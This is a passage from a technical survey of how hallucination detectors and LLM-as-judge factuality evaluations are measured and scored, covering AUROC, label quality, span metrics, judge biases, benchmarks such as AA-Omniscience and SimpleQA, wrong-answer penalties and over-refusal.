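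### Why a good AUROC can give a wrong rate

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gives every correct answer a score between 0.6 and 0.7 and every wrong answer a score between 0.8 and 0.9 has a perfect AUROC of 1. But if an evaluator counts every answer scoring above 0.5 as a hallucination, the measured rate is 100%, whatever the true rate is. A cut-off of 0.95 gives a rate of 0%. Only a cut-off between 0.7 and 0.8 gives the true rate, and finding it requires labelled examples similar to the text being measured.

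Averaging the scores instead of using a cut-off works only if the detector is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of claims with a confidence of 0.8 are true. Bouchard and colleagues found that most of their detectors were poorly calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of more than ten percentage points.

The same detectors were useful for filtering. Removing the half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims with the lowest confidence raised the share of supported claims from 72% to about 90%. Filtering only requires that false claims tend to score lower than true ones, while measuring an error rate requires the number of flagged claims to match the number of false ones.

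### Labels based on word overlap

An AUROC is also unreliable if the labels behind it are wrong. The detector studies that Valjakka and colleagues list used ROUGE to label responses. Suppose the stored answer is "Jane Austen" and the cut-off is 0.3. The response "The novel Emma was written by the celebrated English author Jane Austen" scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination, because only two of its 12 words match. The wrong answer "Jane Smith" scores 0.50 and counts as correct.

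*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much such labels had distorted results. Its researchers tested six detectors on answers from two small models, first with ROUGE labels and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge. These are four of the results for Mistral-7B on real Google queries:

| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank (internal activations) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
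| EigenScore (internal activations) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model's words were) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy went from last of the four detectors to first when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE labels. Perplexity's score fell by 31%, which the paper reports as 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. ROUGE labels had not raised every detector's score. With Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, perplexity rose from 0.733 to 0.789 under the judge.

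Answer length probably caused much of the distortion. Long answers overlap little with short stored answers, so ROUGE labels many of them as hallucinations, and a detector that reacts only to length appears to work. In some tests, simple measures of answer length did about as well as semantic entropy.

The judge's labels are better than ROUGE's but not perfect. The researchers had people check 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE labelled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge labelled as hallucinations. Refusals counted as wrong, so part of a detector's AUROC could come from recognising "I don't know", the problem Kim and colleagues raise.

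### Scoring marked spans

For detectors that mark spans, the result also depends on what counts as a match. Suppose an annotator marks "in 1946" as an error and the detector marks only "1946". Here are five ways to score this:

| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Exact match of boundaries | 0 |
| Shared characters ÷ all characters that either one marked | 0.57 |
| Character F1 | 0.73 |
| Whether the detector's span lies inside the annotator's | 1 |
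| Whether both marked the same sentence | 1 |

Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotations mark characters, words, entities or sentences and on the metric used with each. A published "span-level" score therefore means little unless the unit and metric are also reported.

One study tested how metrics handle disagreement between annotators, using Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 dataset that keeps the spans each annotator marked as hallucinated instead of merging them. Its English test set has 154 responses, with about 11 sets of spans each. When two annotators marked different spans, one person's marks lay inside the other's in 22% of cases. The study treated each annotator in turn as a detector and scored their spans twice, first against the characters that most of the others had marked, then against all the characters that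 at least one other person had marked.

| Metric | Against the majority | Against all marked characters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

Human annotators averaged a character F1 of only 0.65 against the majority, so a detector with a similar score on this set may mark errors about as well as a typical person.

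Belikova and Rykov's own metric, Span Coverage F1, gives full credit when a predicted span lies entirely inside an annotated one, because the detector may have located the error more precisely than the annotator. It gives no credit if the predicted span extends even one character beyond the annotated one. A detector can easily exploit this metric by marking a single character inside each annotated span, which scores a perfect 1.00 while covering only 3.1% of the annotated text on average. The researchers therefore recommend reporting it alongside a measure of overlap.

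## Language models as judges of fact

Many of the methods described so far use a language model to judge factuality. The mistakes it can make depend on the text the evaluator gives it.

| What the judge receives | Example | Errors this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Question, reference answer and response | SimpleQA | Enforcing a wrong reference, rejecting a right answer in different words, or overruling the reference from memory |
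| Claim and evidence | SAFE | Misreading the evidence, filling gaps in it from memory, or accepting false evidence |
| Claim alone | The step in FastFact that skips the search | Accepting any false claim that the judge has also learned |

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared similar judge designs on the same 500 pairs. Balanced accuracy was 92% when the judge had a reference answer, 85% when it had background knowledge instead, and 65% when it had neither. The reference helps partly because a correct answer repeats it, so the judge can simply match the two.

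Giving a judge model a wrong reference answer can be worse than giving it none. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 1,200 responses to questions on finance, maths and reasoning. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, judges' agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.69 with a human-written reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Krumdick and colleagues also checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a popular benchmark, and found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of them.

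### Whether a model that hallucinates can check facts

Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, found that a model that often makes things up can still be a good judge of fact. They asked four models to complete sentences and write short paragraphs, and had people check the results against Wikipedia. FLAN-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, produced the least accurate text. Only 10% of the sentences in its paragraphs were factual, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5. But when the researchers gave it retrieved Wikipedia passages, FLAN-T5 was the best judge overall, ahead of GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT.

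Its success depended on the passages. These are accuracies on FEVER, a set of true and false claims based on Wikipedia:

| Evidence supplied | FLAN-T5 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 82.0% |
| The correct passage | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Ten retrieved passages | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| Ten random passages | 64.8% | 61.5% |
| A sentence pointing to the wrong verdict | 9.4% | 24.0% |
| That sentence and the correct passage | 48.1% | 58.9% |

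A model given good evidence can judge a claim mostly by reading, even if it knows little itself. Without evidence, it has to rely on memory. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, without a reference. Models that answered more questions correctly tended to be better judges, with a correlation of 0.71.

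These judges are all old models, but *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) provides more recent support. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, gave 29 models (the paper's full results list 33) the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the errors himself. Thirteen models made no errors, while Grok 4 made nine, including invented awards.

Monperrus then gave each biography to five judges, along with a list of the false facts he had found across all the models. Each judge had to identify which of them the biography contained and quote the matching text. Precision is the share of flagged errors that were real, and recall is the share of real errors that the judge flagged.

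| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best judge, although its own biography of Monperrus had four errors. The judges had an unusually easy task because they only had to match text to a list of known errors. The 0.93 therefore doesn't show that a judge could find unlisted errors.

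The benchmark also has only one subject and one prompt. Monperrus is an academic with no known namesakes, and a model's result could be quite different for a nurse or for someone with a common name like John Smith. Counting errors favours short answers, and the shortest biography, an eighth the length of the longest, came from one of the error-free models. The labels are unusually reliable because Monperrus knows his own life, but dozens of people would have to repeat the test with their own biographies before the ranking meant much.

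### Memory over evidence

A judge given a reference answer should grade against that answer even if it is wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026) tested this by replacing correct references with false ones. If the reference for a question about a goalkeeper changes from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, the judge should accept "Lehmann" and reject "Buffon". Some replacements were plausible, like this one, and others were random names or terms of the same type.

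They tested 13 judges on four sets of questions. The losses were largest on science questions, where all five judges below had been at least 91% accurate with the original references:

| Judge | Points lost, plausible replacement | Points lost, random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.2 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 19.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 3.5 | 13.8 |
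| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The judges' most common error was marking answers wrong when they matched the false reference. Accuracy barely fell when the false reference was an answer the judge itself had produced, so the errors probably came from what the judge had memorized rather than from trouble following instructions.

Reasoning models seem much less prone to this limitation, though Lee and colleagues call it fundamental. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every set. Asking an older model to reason first isn't enough, since doing so raised GPT-4o's loss on random replacements from 48.7 to 66.2 points.

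A judge's memory should conflict with the reference mainly when the reference is wrong or is newer than the judge's training data. If the reference is wrong, relying on memory can produce the right verdict. Memory can help in the same way when a judge checks claims against web pages. In Guan and colleagues' test with misleading evidence, ChatGPT did better than FLAN-T5, probably because it relied more on what it had learned. But if the aim is to measure faithfulness to a document, any use of memory is a mistake.

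### Favouring the same model or family

Chen and colleagues had judge models choose between their own answer and another model's. When Qwen2.5-72B's answer to an MMLU question was wrong and the other model's was correct, Qwen chose its own answer 73% of the time.

A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one may be unable to identify the correct answer, rather than biased towards its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how often the judge preferred that. Across 37,448 comparisons, only about 10% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control.

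Self-preference varies widely around the average. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong MMLU answers 19 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, while Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no difference. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, three small models preferred their own wrong answers 9 to 12 points more often than those of other models.

These studies measured factual judgments, but the judges compared pairs of responses and had no reference answers. Most factuality tests judge one response at a time, which gives a judge less opportunity to favour its own. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers, and the effect in FACTS Grounding was only about 3%.

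Evidence on whether judges favour related models comes mainly from general quality ratings, and it is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three other judge and model combinations and found no measurable effect.

### Long, fluent and confident text

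Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges favoured answers that were longer, well formatted or free of expressions of doubt. Much of this work concerns general quality, where length and formatting can be merits. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts with no reference. The ratings varied between runs and were generous, apparently because most responses look good on their own.

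Judges can also accept too many sentences as factual. People rated 27% of the sentences in Guan and colleagues' model-written paragraphs as factual. The published precision and recall imply that FLAN-T5 accepted about 26% of all the sentences, ChatGPT 48% and GPT-3.5 68%. Using GPT-3.5 as the judge would therefore have given a hallucination rate of 32%, compared with 73% from people's ratings. All three judges had the same retrieved evidence, so differences in evidence don't explain why their rates differed, but this doesn't prove that fluency was the cause.

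Newer judges still miss many errors in long text. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted errors in the output of research agents. The best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, detected 47.5% of the planted errors in the final reports. Unsupported statements were among the hardest to detect.

### Wording and order

Guan and colleagues tried four wordings of the same question. On completed sentences, the correlation between the model's verdicts and human ones averaged 0.70 for ChatGPT (standard deviation 0.05) and 0.74 for FLAN-T5 (standard deviation 0.01). Krumdick and colleagues also rephrased their instructions and found no meaningful change.

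Changing the task or the information supplied can matter much more, as GPT-4o's results with different FACTS Grounding templates showed. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that adding a policy document to the prompt made GPT-5.6 Sol too strict and lowered its score from 0.74 to 0.58. That study judged whether agents had completed tasks correctly, so the effect may differ in size for factual claims.

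The evidence that order affects verdicts comes from comparisons between two answers, where judges can favour whichever appears first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) recommends judging each pair in both orders and declaring a winner only if the verdicts agree. The order of the labels could also affect a judge that sees only a single claim. An evaluator can check this with a second run that lists "unsupported" before "supported".

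### Partly correct answers

Suppose the reference answer is "20 December" and the response is "December". The guidelines for human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024) count this as incorrect, and so does the automatic grader in *AraDynFact* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in Arabic. Without such a rule, two careful graders could easily disagree.

Model judges are sometimes strict about incomplete answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and three human annotators graded answers from four leading models. The judge agreed with people on 92% of the answers and gave full marks slightly more often, to 40.7% compared with 39.2%. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, but its judge accepted only 62.1%, rejecting some that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough.

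Both studies measured factual verdicts, but their results differ in direction as well as size, so an evaluator can't just subtract a standard allowance for leniency.

### Panels of judges

A majority vote of three judges that are each right 90% of the time will be right 97% of the time if their errors are independent. If they all make the same errors, the vote will be right 90% of the time and cost three times as much as using one judge.

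Real panels fall somewhere in between. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, three judges with reference answers agreed with people better together than separately, reaching a kappa of 0.79. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that when one specialised judge was wrong about a health response, three language models repeated its verdict 56% of the time, against 28% expected by chance. The three models' median verdict never beat the best single judge and was up to 12.8 points worse. But the best judge was identified using the same data, and an evaluator without human labels wouldn't know which one to pick.

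The mix of models in a panel also matters. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the strongest judges were more accurate than open ones but shared more of their errors with each other. The errors of a strong judge and an open one were nearly independent, with a correlation of 0.07. However, the study tested preferences between responses. The panel with the most independent errors also didn't always have the most accurate majority.

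*GPBam* (2026), a German law benchmark, takes the median score of three judges from different developers. It also has them grade the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. If the solution to a different case gets a high score, something is wrong with the judges. Factuality tests could easily add similar checks.

### Other remedies

If a judge must quote evidence before giving its verdict, a program can check whether the quotation appears in the source, which makes some of the judge's mistakes easy to catch. Monperrus required quotations but didn't test the judges without them, so his results don't show how much this helped. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent results once they added their control. While reasoning, a judge can also copy an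 error from the answer it is grading.

Retrieved passages raised FLAN-T5's accuracy on FEVER by 19 points and ChatGPT's by 11. With random passages, both models were much less accurate than with no evidence, so a poor search can be worse than no search.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* found that both the model and the information in its prompt affected whether a judge was too strict or too lenient. If an evaluator changes the judge between two tests, the models being tested can seem to improve when only the grading has changed. Keeping the same version of the judge prevents this, but the judge keeps its biases and its knowledge gradually goes out of date.

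**Small trained judges** take little compute to run and are easy to keep unchanged, but they may not work on new kinds of text. Guan and colleagues trained a 780-million-parameter model on FEVER, where it reached 94.6% accuracy, slightly above FLAN-T5. On sentences from model-written paragraphs, its correlation with human verdicts was 0.47, compared with 0.67 for FLAN-T5.

### When the judge knows less than the model

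A judge without references or evidence can rank better models below worse ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove this in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* for yes-or-no questions when every tested model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 such questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A also gets 5 of the other 20 right and B gets 15.

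| Model | Truly correct | Matches the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 80 + 15 shared errors = 95 |
| B | 95 | 80 + 5 shared errors = 85 |

B loses a point whenever it avoids an error that the judge makes. Real models' errors don't overlap this neatly, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to grade ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking changed considerably, even though 79% of Llama's answers were correct.

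A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank two models in the wrong order. If it agrees with the truth on a share *r* of items, its errors can shift a model's score by up to 1 − *r* in either direction. To guarantee the right order, two models' scores must differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 16 percentage points at 92% agreement. This is the worst case, but the judge in *Blind Men and the Elephant* shifted scores by only 1.4 points on average at that level of agreement.

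An evaluator can correct the bias by having people label a random sample:

corrected score = judge's average score + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample.

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge's agreement with the truth is no higher than the model's true score, no unbiased correction of this general kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. For example, if 95% of a model's claims are true and the judge classifies 92% of all the claims correctly, 500 human labels plus any number of judge verdicts are no more informative than 1,000 human labels alone.

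A good reference can make judging much easier than answering, which makes the limit less of a problem. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, could judge better with human-written references than GPT-4o could without them. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references, its agreement with experts in paired comparisons fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on questions it couldn't answer.

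## Turning verdicts into a score

After a judge labels each claim or answer, the evaluator combines the verdicts into a score. The formula determines how much leaving out a doubtful claim or declining to answer a question raises or lowers a model's score. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, so the formula can also affect how often the next version guesses.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

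A model can raise its factual precision by writing less. The invented biography of Ilse Varnholt had 10 supported claims out of 12, a precision of 83%. The single sentence "Ilse Varnholt was a Danish engineer" has a precision of 100% but gives very little information.

Recall should correct for this, but nobody knows how many facts a biography ought to contain. The researchers who built SAFE therefore used a stand-in, a target number of supported claims called *K*. For a response with *S* supported claims out of *T*, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues define the measures as follows:

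precision = *S* ÷ *T*

recall up to *K* = *S* ÷ *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A response with no supported claims scores 0. Here is how a short response and a long one compare with two values of *K*:

| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 10 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| Precision | 100% | 80% |
| F1@10 | 100% | 89% |
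| F1@40 | 40% | 89% |

The short response scores higher if *K* is 12 or less, and the long one scores higher if *K* is 13 or more. The long one contains ten unsupported claims whatever the value of *K*.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims. If that median comes from the responses under test, adding a wordy model to the comparison can raise *K* and lower the other models' scores. A single *K* also doesn't suit every prompt, because a question about one event may need five claims and a question about a country's history may need a hundred.

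The alternative is to list the facts that a good response must include. Suppose an evaluator lists eight for Varnholt, including the Rovsund Bridge. If the short response contains six of them and the long one contains four, recall is 75% for the short response and 50% for the long one, whereas recall up to 40 was 25% and 100%. Many of the long response's true claims were about less important things.

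Such a list takes much more work than choosing a number because someone has to write one for every prompt. Two experts could easily disagree about whether Varnholt's medal belongs on it, and a model gets no credit for a useful fact that the experts forgot. Lists work best when the task limits what belongs on them, as with AMBER's lists of the objects visible in a photograph, but there is no obvious list for an open-ended prompt like "Tell me about Denmark."

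### Five scores from the same answers

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 short questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 20.

| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 60% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | correct ÷ (correct + wrong) | 75% |
| Wrong share of all questions | wrong ÷ all questions | 20% |
| Net score | 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions | 40 |
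| AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all responses that aren't correct | 50% |

The wrong share is the chance that someone who asks one of these questions will get a false answer. AA-Omniscience's rate instead measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

That rate can rise as a model learns more. Suppose the next version learns the answers to 16 of the 20 questions that the model declined and 4 of the 20 that it got wrong. It now has 80 correct answers, 16 wrong ones and 4 refusals. Its net score has risen from 40 to 64, but its hallucination rate has gone from 50% to 16 ÷ 20 = 80%. The rate rose because errors fell by only a fifth, while the total of errors and refusals fell by half.

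One advantage of the formula is that it leaves out correct answers, so adding easy questions that every model gets right doesn't change the rate. Adding them would raise accuracy and lower the wrong share.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. It launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy and ambiguous ones. Models answer without web search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident.

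A judge gives each response one of four grades. If the stored heating value of a type of coke is 24.8, then "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. With *c* correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect answers, and *a* abstentions, the two main formulas are

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*).

At launch, only three of 36 models had an index above 0, with Claude 4.1 Opus first at 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so Grok 4 gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 gave about 49.

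Scores have risen a lot since then. By around September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led on the original questions with a score of 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. MiniCPM5-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer OpenBMB, had the lowest hallucination rate on that page, at 1%.

Artificial Analysis (2026), in *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model*, gave the model an index of −1 and noted that it declined "the vast majority" of questions. The article gives no exact share, but the index and the model's 1% hallucination rate nearly determine it. Even allowing for rounding, these scores are possible only if the model got about 1% of the questions wrong and at most about 1% right, so it must have declined around 98%.

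On the download page for OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*, someone asked why the model was beating the largest models and suggested advertising the result. OpenBMB replied that small models can get a low hallucination rate by refusing often, and that the rate should be read alongside the answer rate and accuracy.

The next table compares four models on the original questions. Artificial Analysis published the accuracy and index for Claude Fable 5 and for MiniCPM5-2B (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a larger relative of the one-billion-parameter model. The remaining shares are approximate and follow from the formulas.

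| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partially correct | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 72% | −12 | 22% |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 0–1% | 1% | 98% | −1 | 1% |

Fable 5.1 and MiniCPM5-2B gave wrong answers to similar shares of the questions, but Fable 5.1 has a hallucination rate of 73% and MiniCPM5-2B has a rate of 22%. Counting only answers that were either right or wrong, Fable 5.1 was right about three-quarters of the time and MiniCPM5-2B less than a third of the time.

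Fable 5.1 answered slightly more questions correctly than Fable 5 but also made more errors, so its AA-Omniscience index stayed the same. Anthropic reports a similar result for Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model without Fable's extra safety classifiers. Mythos 5.1 declined only 2% of the questions, fewer than Mythos 5, and its score did not improve.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) results page, the company now calls the index a "net score" and warns that most models score lower because the questions changed. Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46, so removing easy questions is unlikely to be the only difference. Across 86 models, net scores on the public questions averaged 0.2 points below those on the private ones, so there is no sign that leaked answers have inflated the results.

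Gemini 4 Carbon leads version 1.1 with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, so it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 gets about 22% wrong. A user who can easily check answers might prefer Fable 5.1, and one who can't would probably prefer Carbon.

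### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this rewards guessing. If a model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero, and this remains true for models with web search when the search finds no clear answer.

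"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, rates responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

A real comparison comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

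| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

### Penalties and confidence thresholds

The remedy they propose is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

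*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

This is above 0 only if *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). An evaluator who wants models to answer only when they are more than *t* confident should therefore set *L* ÷ (1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives

*L* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but that penalty gives a threshold of 67%. The 2026 paper uses 3.) Giving *t* points for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

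Anthropic's net score, which the 2026 paper takes from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It therefore implies a confidence threshold of 50% for answering, as does the Omniscience Index. Accuracy implies a threshold of 0%.

F1@*K* also has a threshold, and it can be low. While a response has fewer than *K* supported claims, the score is 2*S* ÷ (*T* + *K*), and adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The short response above scored 40% with *K* at 40, so any claim with a better than 20% chance of being supported would help. Adding ten guesses, three of them supported, would raise the score to 43%. Once a response has *K* supported claims, another claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already there.

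Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in several national exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the evaluator should state the penalty in the prompt, as exam instructions do, and apply it in the main benchmarks rather than only in special hallucination tests. A model can then guess when the stated penalty is zero and hold back when it is high.

To test this, Kalai and colleagues gave four models a simple way to reduce errors on SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and declines if they don't. These are the scores for two of the models:

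| Score | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro with check | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 61% | 49% | 42% |
| Net score, penalty not stated | 43 | 52 | 5 | 28 |
| Net score, penalty stated | 46 | 55 | 18 | 30 |

The check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it raised the net score whether or not the prompt stated the penalty, which suggests that applying the penalty matters more than stating it. Without the check, stating the penalty still helped the models, most of all Grok 4, whose net score rose from 2 to 22.

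The paper also reports that the method improved scores when the prompt stated that wrong answers carried no penalty. But in that case the researchers changed the method so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining to answer. The improvement is therefore evidence that trying twice helps, but it isn't evidence about abstention.

### Who chooses the penalty

The right penalty depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. Artificial Analysis, in its announcement of *AA-Omniscience* (2025), similarly distinguishes facts, which a model should never make up, from code, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

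Changing the penalty for a wrong answer can change which model scores higher. On the estimated shares above, Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty is less than about half a point, and Carbon scores higher if it is more. The net score uses a penalty of 1, which puts Carbon ahead, but there is no basis in the models themselves for choosing 1.

Stating the penalty makes a test fairer but not more realistic. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. A model could follow a stated threshold well and still guess freely when nobody mentions one.

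A judge that accepts wrong answers also weakens the penalty. If it accepts 10% of them, guessing under a one-point penalty becomes worthwhile above 44% confidence instead of 50%.

### Refusing too much

A model that declines questions it could have answered is less useful, but a net score gives 0 for every declined question, whether or not the model could have answered it. High penalties favor refusal even more. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models in the SimpleQA experiment scored below 0 without the consistency check, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored higher.

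One way to detect over-refusal is to make the model answer. Kalai and colleagues reran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, telling it that only correct answers counted and that it should guess. The share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, so declining had usually been the sensible choice.

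MiniCPM5-1B's refusals were probably sensible too, at least on these questions. Three models of similar size that guessed more had indexes between −83 and −89, so they must have got fewer than 9% of the questions right. But AA-Omniscience contains only hard questions, so its results can't show whether MiniCPM5-1B also refuses easy ones. Testing that requires questions the model can answer.

### Hedged answers

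The labels "correct", "wrong" and "declined" leave out much of what people do when they are unsure. A model could reply that Varnholt "probably" graduated in 1946, say that she graduated in the mid-1940s, or ask which Varnholt the user means. Kalai and colleagues call the three labels "a false trichotomy" but defend them as an improvement on two.

A net score deducts as many points for "probably 1946" as for an unhedged "1946" if the judge marks both as wrong, so the model gains nothing by warning the reader. If the judge instead counts every hedged error as an abstention, a model can add "probably" to all its answers, earn points for the correct ones and lose none for the rest.

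Asking for a numerical confidence with each answer avoids having to interpret such words. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, does this and reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. But calibration error isn't a hallucination rate either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration error of 0, while one that gave only correct answers with 0% confidence would have the worst possible score.

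## Human labels and the validation of automatic metrics

The scores in the last section are all calculated from verdicts. Researchers usually test automatic verdicts by comparing them with gold labels, human annotations that they treat as correct. But people also miss errors and disagree about what counts as one, so a checker's measured accuracy depends partly on who wrote the labels and what rules they followed.

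### How people label errors

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) used crowd workers to check 2,250 news summaries. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) relied mostly on specialists in hallucination detection, and its 660 summaries came from passages on which automatic detectors often disagreed. *FACTORY* (Chen and colleagues) used people to check long responses against the web.

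| | FRANK | FaithBench | FACTORY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Crowd workers, three per sentence | 11 people, two or three per summary | 25 people |
| Unit | Sentence | Any stretch of words | Claims within a sentence |
| Evidence | The news article | The source passage | Web search |
| Labels | Factual, or a type of error | Unwanted, questionable or benign | Supported, unsupported or inconclusive |

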